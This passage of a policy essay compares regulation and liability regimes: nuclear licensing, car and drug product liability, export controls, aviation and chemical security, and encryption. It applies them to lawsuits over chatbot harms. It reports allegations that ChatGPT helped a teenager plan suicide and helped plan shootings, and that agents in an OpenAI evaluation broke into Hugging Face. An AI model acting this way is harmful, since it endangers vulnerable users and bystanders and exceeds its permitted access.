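Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) replied that the study gave misleading weight to early demonstration reactors and hid the real cost by using "overnight" figures, which leave out interest during construction. The second objection matters a great deal for American plants. Beaver Valley's first unit in Pennsylvania took six years from construction permit to operating licence, and its second took 13. If spending is spread evenly, interest at 10 per cent adds about 35 per cent to the overnight cost over six years and nearly doubles the cost over 13. The finding that countries differed still stands, and if anything the overnight figures understate the damage done by American delays.

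Some of those delays clearly came from regulation. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, as the caseload grew sixfold while the staff grew by only half. A 1971 court decision then required fuller environmental reviews, which added about two years to pending cases. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities often had to change plants they had already partly built. Yet orders for new reactors had slowed before the accident, and utilities placed none after 1978.

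Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Later plants of the same design also tended to cost more than the first, although manufacturers normally expect experience to lower costs.

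This makes it unlikely that regulation was the main cause, but it doesn't settle how much regulation contributed, because some supervision exists to produce documentation the regulator demands, and some workers stand idle because a new rule has changed the drawings. But the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, had a combined licence to build and operate, which removed the old second hearing, and they still cost more than $30 billion. Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially when requirements changed during construction, and poor project management and a lack of standard designs added to the expense. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) notes that many energy analysts blame the concentration of authority in a single nuclear regulator, in contrast to the way governments regulated electricity. South Korea's experience suggests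 that licensing in advance doesn't have to make reactors as expensive as they are in America.

### Rewriting the licensing rules

Congress has been trying to speed up licensing since 2019, when it told the NRC to write rules suited to reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. The existing rules assume water-cooled designs, so developers of other types have had to apply for exemptions. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to include in its mission a commitment not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

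President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went much further. It accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks while ignoring the dangers of other energy sources, and ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's rules, with fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. The complaint about other sources has some merit, because blocking a reactor prevents any accident there but leaves people breathing polluted air every day if a coal plant runs in its place.

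Part 53, the optional new rule for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It lets developers use risk analysis to justify design choices that the older rules would have prescribed. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expects approvals in 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half or more. An earlier NRC estimate projected savings of $54 million to $68 million for a single applicant. However, a 2018 MIT study expressed doubt that a new licensing route would speed anything up.

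In July the NRC proposed a broader, 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finished a rule on demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorised. Developers can now use test data from these reactors to support a commercial application, but must identify any differences in design or site that affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Some early testing will therefore take place under an agency that also promotes nuclear power, a combination of roles that Congress ended in 1974, but the NRC still decides whether to grant the commercial licence.

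The expert committee that had doubts about Fermi 1 will have a narrower role. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that, under a rule announced in November, the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety questions. It would still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1. This change is among the easier ones to defend, because interviews by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit group, found that the committee's reviews of familiar designs were slow and generally not useful, but that its reviews of new ones were valuable.

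Radiation limits are more contentious. Plants must currently keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The NRC wants to replace this principle with precautions that get stricter as doses approach the limit, which would remain 100 millirem a year for the public. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The physicist Frank von Hippel calls the administration's approach reckless in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* (2026). Scientists still disagree about how much harm very low doses do, so the dispute is partly over who should bear the consequences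 of that uncertainty.

Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but fear that too many changes at once will slow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By July 2026 it was working on more than 25 new rules while reorganising its staff. They also worry about public trust, as does Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power. He criticised the administration for firing an NRC commissioner and placing staff from its cost-cutting office inside the agency.

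## Who is responsible when a product is used in a way its maker did not intend?

Congress caps a nuclear plant owner's liability after an accident. Most manufacturers have no such cap, but for much of the twentieth century American courts required them to make a product reasonably safe for its "intended use", and usually excused them if someone came to harm in any other way. This rule is close to Perault's point about hammers. Two cases about Chevrolets show how much depended on how a court defined a car's intended use.

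### Does a carmaker intend collisions?

In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a driver died when another car hit the side of his Chevrolet and the left side collapsed. The plaintiff argued that a frame with rails around the edge, which other cars already had, would have protected the driver better than the Chevrolet's X-shaped frame. A divided federal appeals court dismissed the claim. The majority wrote that "the intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions," even if the manufacturer can foresee them. It thought safer cars might be desirable, but only a legislature could require them.

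The majority relied on a 1950 New York case about a farm worker who caught his hands in an onion-topping machine. The New York court had held that a manufacturer met its duty if the machine did its job and had no hidden dangers. A Maryland Law Review note, *"Intended Use" And The Unsafe Automobile* (1968), points out that by the 1960s courts often required guards on farm machinery even against obvious dangers, while judges in car cases still cited the onion-topping case. The note suggests that these judges feared burdening the car industry and thought passengers accepted the risks of driving.

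Erling Larsen's case reached a different appeals court two years later. In February 1964 he was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. The solid steering shaft began less than three inches in front of the front tyres, so it took the first force of the crash. Larsen claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safer to crash in, and the trial court agreed.

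The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), in an opinion by Judge Floyd Gibson. General Motors had already conceded that its cars must be reasonably safe for their intended use, so the dispute was over whether that use included collisions. Gibson reasoned that people buy cars to drive on crowded roads, where some collisions are statistically inevitable. He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. He concluded that a manufacturer that knows this cannot exclude collisions from a car's intended use, and called General Motors' reading "much too narrow and unrealistic". The same reasoning applied when the driver was at fault, because careless drivers are foreseeable too.

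General Motors also argued that the 1966 vehicle safety Act had made safety standards a job for regulators. Gibson pointed to a clause in the Act that allows courts to hold a carmaker liable even if it meets every federal standard.

The manufacturer's duty was only to take reasonable care, which meant weighing the likelihood and severity of injury against the burden of preventing it, much the same comparison as in Shavell's model. Carmakers did not have to build an accident-proof car, or "one that floats on water", and knife makers did not have to warn buyers that knives cut. A carmaker was also liable only for the additional injury its design caused. If a crash would have done $30,000 of harm in a reasonably designed car and did $100,000 in the actual one, the manufacturer would owe $70,000. General Motors objected that this was hard to calculate, and Gibson answered that difficulty was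 no reason to leave an injured driver with nothing. The decision allowed Larsen to take his claim to trial but did not find that the Corvair's steering column was defective.

According to the Maryland note, nobody had previously won an appeal on the theory that a car's design had made crash injuries worse. The new rule took about a decade to prevail. In 1974 Judge Paul Roney, in *Perez v. Ford Motor Company*, said the question was still unsettled in most jurisdictions. In that case, a car had hit a pickup truck from behind and the truck's cab had come off its chassis, killing one passenger. Ford had persuaded the trial judge that such a collision was not "normal use" of the truck. Roney held that the phrase referred to what the driver was doing, and this driver had been driving normally. In 1977 the court that had decided *Evans* overruled it. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of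 judges, lawyers and academics, included the *Larsen* principle in its influential summary of product liability law.

### When misuse excuses the manufacturer

Misuse is a harder case than a collision in ordinary driving, but courts have tended to treat both by asking what the manufacturer could reasonably expect. In a 1962 case that Gibson cited, a 14-month-old had swallowed furniture polish. The manufacturer correctly said that the polish was not meant for drinking, but people keep polish in homes with small children, and the court upheld the family's award.

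The treatment of speeding changed more slowly. In 1967 the *Evans* court held that General Motors didn't have to fit a device limiting a car's speed, after a driver going 115 miles an hour hit another car. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver had taken a Mercury Cougar above 100 miles an hour on tyres that were not safe at that speed, and another appeals court upheld a judgment against Ford for failing to warn adequately. Ford had sold the car partly on its power, so it could expect some buyers to use it.

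The rules now differ between states, but foreseeability is usually central. In Michigan, where Larsen crashed, a statute protects manufacturers from liability for misuse unless it was reasonably foreseeable. California's standard jury instructions make the defence harder by requiring the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages, since juries in most states divide responsibility by percentage. Even when the misuse was foreseeable, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, often by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and that the defect caused the harm.

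The 2025 verdict against Tesla shows how responsibility can be divided. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs said Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

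A federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the victims' $129 million in losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict sets no precedent, but the division fits NHTSA's finding that "foreseeable driver misuse" played a part in other Autopilot crashes. McGee was clearly at fault, but the jury still thought Tesla should have planned for drivers like him. The two people he hit had never agreed to Tesla's instructions or seen its warnings.

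### Drugs approved for one use and prescribed for another

American drug law requires a company to name a drug's intended use in advance and prove that the drug works for it. The earlier Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but let companies sell a new drug without testing it.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison. It checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and the law did not require any other tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because it was sold as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. The company's owner denied responsibility and said he could not have foreseen the deaths, though a simple animal test would have revealed the danger.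 In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies, mostly in Europe. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to clear it without better evidence of safety. But the company seeking approval had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. It didn't need the FDA's permission to do this. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, and the FDA later traced 17 affected American births.

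Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. A new drug now needed the FDA's positive approval, and the company had to show in controlled studies that it worked. Proof of effectiveness was the main requirement, but it had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The existing safety rule had also largely kept thalidomide off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and dubious remedies for years, and the thalidomide disaster gave his bill the support it had lacked.

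The rules on experiments were a more direct response to the disaster. Before anyone takes the first dose in a trial, the company must now send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold. This is fully a development rule, because it applies years before the company has a product to sell. Chemists don't need the FDA's permission to invent a molecule or test it in a dish.

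The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the company states on the label. A doctor may prescribe it for something else, a practice known as off-label use, because the FDA regulates drugs and leaves medical practice largely to the states. The manufacturer generally may not promote such uses. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children. Drug law is nearly the reverse of what Perault describes, because the government closely controls development and the finished product but gives licensed professionals wide freedom over use.

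Off-label use is common, and the evidence for it is often weak. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford (2006) studied 160 common drugs in the United States and estimated that 21 per cent of prescriptions in 2001 were off-label, and that 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support. Tewodros Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec and found that patients taking a drug off-label without strong evidence had adverse reactions 54 per cent more often than patients taking drugs for approved uses. There was no clear difference when strong evidence supported the off-label use. Patients on unproven treatments may have been sicker in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the result suggests that a lack of evidence is more dangerous than departing from the label. For children and people with rare diseases, an off-label drug is sometimes the best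 treatment available, because no company has paid for a trial.

Requiring proof also delays good drugs. Sam Peltzman, the economist who later challenged the car safety standards, reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year in the rest of the decade. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. However, the decline had begun before 1962, and some of the missing drugs may have had little value. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) improved on this analysis by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. They found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but considerably more in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of the fall.

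The 1962 law also removed many useless products. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, it rated 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Part of the delay came from a shortage of staff. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers in return for deadlines, which sped up decisions without dropping the requirement for proof. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn.

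Approval for stated uses would hardly work for a general-purpose AI model, since almost everything people did with it would be off-label. Patients normally get a drug for an unapproved use from a doctor, who has training, a duty to them and a licence to lose. There is usually no such person involved when, for example, a teenager talks to a chatbot at night. The rule on trials would be easier to apply to AI, because it covers people's first exposure to something untested and does not depend on knowing every later use.

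### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. In its reply that November, OpenAI listed "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot among the possible causes of his death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

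The family alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death and write a note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. Their complaint treats this as a design fault. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help the family show that a safer design was available. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

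OpenAI's defence rests partly on its rules for using ChatGPT. Adam was too young to use it without a parent's permission, and the terms prohibited seeking advice on self-harm and bypassing safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that, according to OpenAI, he repeatedly disguised his intentions. OpenAI also told users in its terms not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

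OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats, and that the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

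The argument that the use was unforeseeable looks like the weakest part of this defence. A company that prohibits users from asking for self-harm advice, and builds safeguards for those who ask anyway, evidently expects some of them to ask. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. OpenAI published the figure after Adam's death, but with that many users such conversations are as statistically inevitable as Gibson's collisions. OpenAI can argue that it couldn't foresee a user working around the safeguards so persistently, but under California's test it would have to show that such persistence was highly extraordinary.

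The argument about cause is much stronger. OpenAI says Adam's distress began before he used ChatGPT. Similarly, the steering column in *Larsen* did not cause the collision. Under *Larsen*, the family could still claim that ChatGPT made things worse, but a court cannot apportion a death between causes as it can the cost of an injury. The family will have to persuade a jury that Adam would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. The 100 referrals to help are evidence that OpenAI tried to protect him, but also that its system detected the danger many times and kept the conversation going.

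No jury has heard the Raines' case against OpenAI yet. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a new judge took over. The Raines opposed combining the suits and OpenAI supported it, according to the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs who had asked to combine them blame several design choices, including a memory that stores intimate details and a manner that imitates human empathy. They also noted that appeals courts had decided very little about harm from chatbots.

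By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

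### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability applies only to products, and courts have often refused to treat words and ideas as products. The first important ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in a suit Megan Garcia brought in Florida against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of them. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

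This was a ruling by one trial judge on whether the case could continue. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Settlements like this weaken one of the main arguments for relying on courts, which is that lawsuits reveal information about risks. Catherine Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) proposes product liability as a transitional measure that would produce this information while governments work out rules to apply in advance. Ifeoma Ajunwa (2025), reviewing the article for Jotwell, supports this as a temporary solution but worries that developers will "break things and pay damages later". She also doubts that ordinary users can match the companies' legal resources, or that courts can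 put a price on harms such as lost privacy. Lawsuits have forced companies to hand over records, but the public learns much less when the transcripts are sealed or the parties settle.

State governments are taking another route. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas also sued in October, under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not. Such a claim depends mostly on what the company said and knew, so pointing to a user's misuse helps the company much less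 here than in the Raine case.

Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, after agents in one of the company's evaluations broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident did not involve any customer's use of a product. If the claim succeeds, a court will have applied liability directly to development.

### When the user is the attacker

Suits over violence are harder for plaintiffs because courts often treat someone else's deliberate crime as breaking the link between a manufacturer's fault and the victim's injury, unless the manufacturer should have guarded against it. In 2005, Congress went further and barred most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, with some exceptions, but no comparable federal law protects AI developers.

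A widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has answered that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

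It is harder to claim that OpenAI could not have known in the case of the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families there filed seven suits in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT was dangerously defective and that OpenAI failed to report the attacker after her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If the account was flagged, the company had information about this particular user. In 1976 California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. It is an open question whether a similar duty covers a company with hundreds of millions of users. A broad duty would require OpenAI to read and report many more private conversations, most of them from people who would never hurt anyone.

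The combined California proceeding includes a case that falls between these two types. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the case, in which a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly with encouragement from ChatGPT. His mother, like the couple in Key Largo, had no say in how he used the product.

### New liability laws

EU legislation has settled several questions that American courts are still debating. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. The rules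 on high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act use a similar idea.

Claimants need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use. An injured user's own fault may reduce the damages, but a third party's contribution does not. If the Key Largo crash had happened under such a law and a court had found Autopilot defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation, although it might have recovered some of it from McGee.

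In most countries, manufacturers are still not liable if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a good deal for AI models, whose developers often learn about dangerous behaviour only after release. The directive needs national laws to take effect and doesn't cover products already on the market, so it will be some time before courts show how generous it is to claimants.

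In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in the autumn of 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused. The senators argued that such liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents acting outside anyone's control. Criminal penalties would go well beyond *Larsen*, which only required manufacturers to pay for part of the harm.

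Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the opposite for some uses in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from civil suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work and where they fail. This resembles the rule for prescription drugs in most states, where a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. But the drug rule developed alongside compulsory trials and FDA approval, while her bill would require only disclosure. The bill also would not address cases like that of Adam Raine, who used a chatbot directly rather than through a professional.

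## What happened when civilian technologies were turned into weapons?

Lawsuits and prison sentences deter people who expect to survive and have something to lose. They do little to deter a hijacker who intends to die, and no court can take back a bomb that a government has already tested. Governments have therefore tried to prevent deliberate diversion by controlling who can get a technology or by making the target harder to attack.

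### India's 1974 test and the nuclear suppliers

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed to run. India extracted plutonium from CIRUS's spent fuel for the nuclear device it exploded on 18 May 1974. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified records, describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax.

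The American restriction was a promise about use. In 1956 India had agreed to use the heavy water only for research into and the use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". In 1970 Washington warned that it would not count any nuclear explosion as peaceful, whatever its aim. India disagreed, and called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Schneider (1974), an American diplomat, set out this history in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test to the US ambassador to India, Daniel Patrick Moynihan. India had said openly that it was studying nuclear explosives, and Schneider found "no dissimulation" in its statements. Schneider also recalled a 1972 warning from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

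The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required international inspection of exported nuclear materials and equipment, but it did not discourage exporters from selling the most sensitive technologies: enrichment, which concentrates the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. American officials proposed talks with other suppliers in March 1974, two months before India's nuclear test, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The test made the proposal more urgent. Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

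Seven countries, including France and the Soviet Union, agreed on guidelines for nuclear exports in 1975. They listed items that they would export only if the buyer accepted inspections, and promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines had no legal force, and the group worked by consensus so that France would join. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and revived only after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members then widened the controls and began to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. In 2008 they exempted India from that condition, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) recounts, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

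The export controls came too late to affect India's first test, so their value depends on whether they stopped anyone else. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that countries that received sensitive nuclear transfers were more likely to acquire weapons. That supports restricting exports, although the countries that seek help may also be the ones that most want a bomb.

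*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) reached a gloomier conclusion from the history of the gas centrifuge, the machine most often used to enrich uranium. It found that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold, and that a secret programme is very hard to detect. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when suppliers were just starting to organise. Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a weapon, which Kemp attributes to their ties to other countries and the stigma attached to nuclear arms. Export controls probably delayed proliferation, especially in states with weak engineering, but they can't explain why countries such as Sweden and Italy, which had the technology, didn't build weapons.

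### Cockpit doors and flight students

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners that worked as Boeing had designed them. That November Congress ordered stronger cockpit doors. The resulting rule, the FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), required doors to stop handgun bullets and withstand blows of 300 joules, 50 percent more than the toughest level in an existing door-security standard. The FAA wanted the doors to delay an intruder until the crew could act, and did not require them to keep out someone with unlimited time. The FAA could move quickly because an international group of specialists had been working on cockpit security since 1999. By the deadline of 9 April 2003, some 10,000 aircraft had new doors, including 5,800 in the United States. Flight International put the price of a door at between $23,000 and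 $55,000.

The cockpit door requirement was a product rule, and it works whoever the attacker is. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed air marshals cost $180 million. American regulators usually accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Both estimates depend on guesses about how many attacks would otherwise have happened, but the gap between them is so wide that the ranking is probably right. Passengers added to the protection from the doors because they had learned to resist hijackers. Those on the fourth plane hijacked on September 11 fought back that morning, once they heard what had happened to the other planes.

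A strong cockpit door can also protect an attacker who is already inside. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The door also can't keep anyone out while a pilot has it open in flight. In 2023 the FAA required a second barrier on new aircraft, then delayed the deadline by a year to 2026, which AVweb's *FAA Delays Secondary Cockpit Barrier Mandate* describes as a compromise between airlines and pilots. Aircraft already in service still don't need one. In August the pilots' union asked the FAA to require the barrier on those aircraft too, as Kirby (2026) reports in *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*.

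Congress also tried to stop attackers before they boarded a plane or learned to fly one. It moved passenger screening from the airlines to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Because several of the hijackers had trained at American flight schools, foreign students must now pass a government security check before they start. TSA's *Flight Training Security Program* (2024) reports that this vetting has identified a number of potential threats, some of whom already held pilot's licences. It gives no total, and in 2012 congressional auditors had to tell the agency to find out why some foreigners had obtained American licences without a check. American citizens don't need one. The check costs only $140 for five years, so it needn't catch many people to be worthwhile.

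### Fertiliser and other explosive precursors

In April 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Congress did not tell the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales until December 2007. In 2011 the department proposed a rule requiring buyers and sellers to register so that it could check their names against a list of suspected terrorists, but it has never finished the rule.

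The European Union has gone further with Regulation 2019/1148, which replaced a weaker 2013 law and has applied since February 2021. It covers ammonium nitrate and several other chemicals. Members of the public may not buy or possess these chemicals above set concentrations, although national governments may license people to have some of them. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Farmers and other professional users can still buy the chemicals, but sellers must check their identity, trade and intended use.

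The exemption for professionals makes the law tolerable but is also its main weakness. Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a fertiliser bomb in Oslo in 2011, had registered a farming business and bought his fertiliser through it. Bombers can also switch to materials that are not restricted. After Northern Ireland restricted strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 1972, the IRA went on making bombs with weaker grades. Attacks are too rare, and depend on too many other things, for anyone to tell how many the European rules have prevented. The rules may help most by getting sellers to report suspicious purchases, because a bomber who has to visit several shops is more likely to be noticed.

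Of the five kinds of rule, the precursor limits and the nuclear suppliers' guidelines are closest to operator rules, because they determine who may have a technology. The match is inexact because they apply when the technology is sold or transferred, before anyone misuses it.

### Encryption: a control that leaked

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw this as a threat to its work. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, the agency first tried unsuccessfully to stop the government from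 funding cryptography research. It then warned that a scientific symposium would break the rules on arms exports. After a public row and hearings in Congress, the agency began talking to universities in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

That agreement broke down as the internet spread. The government classed encryption products as munitions, so companies could sell strong versions abroad only if they got an exemption, for instance by storing a spare key for the authorities. For much of the 1990s, the usual limit for exported software was a 40-bit key, which has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second could test them all in about 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so no one could test every possible 128-bit key. Banks and online shops needed the stronger encryption, and foreign companies could sell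 it.

The controls also had to stop the spread of software that people could copy for free. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a free encryption program, as a book that anyone could export and scan. The next year a National Academies panel concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Court rulings on free speech weakened the government's legal position, and it dropped most of the restrictions around 2000.

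According to Vermeer, the export controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption worldwide, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. American software companies probably lost sales. Engineers had also built the weak export versions into common standards, where they caused security flaws long after the rules ended. Researchers found some of these flaws in police and emergency radios in 2023.

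### Recombinant DNA: restraint by scientists

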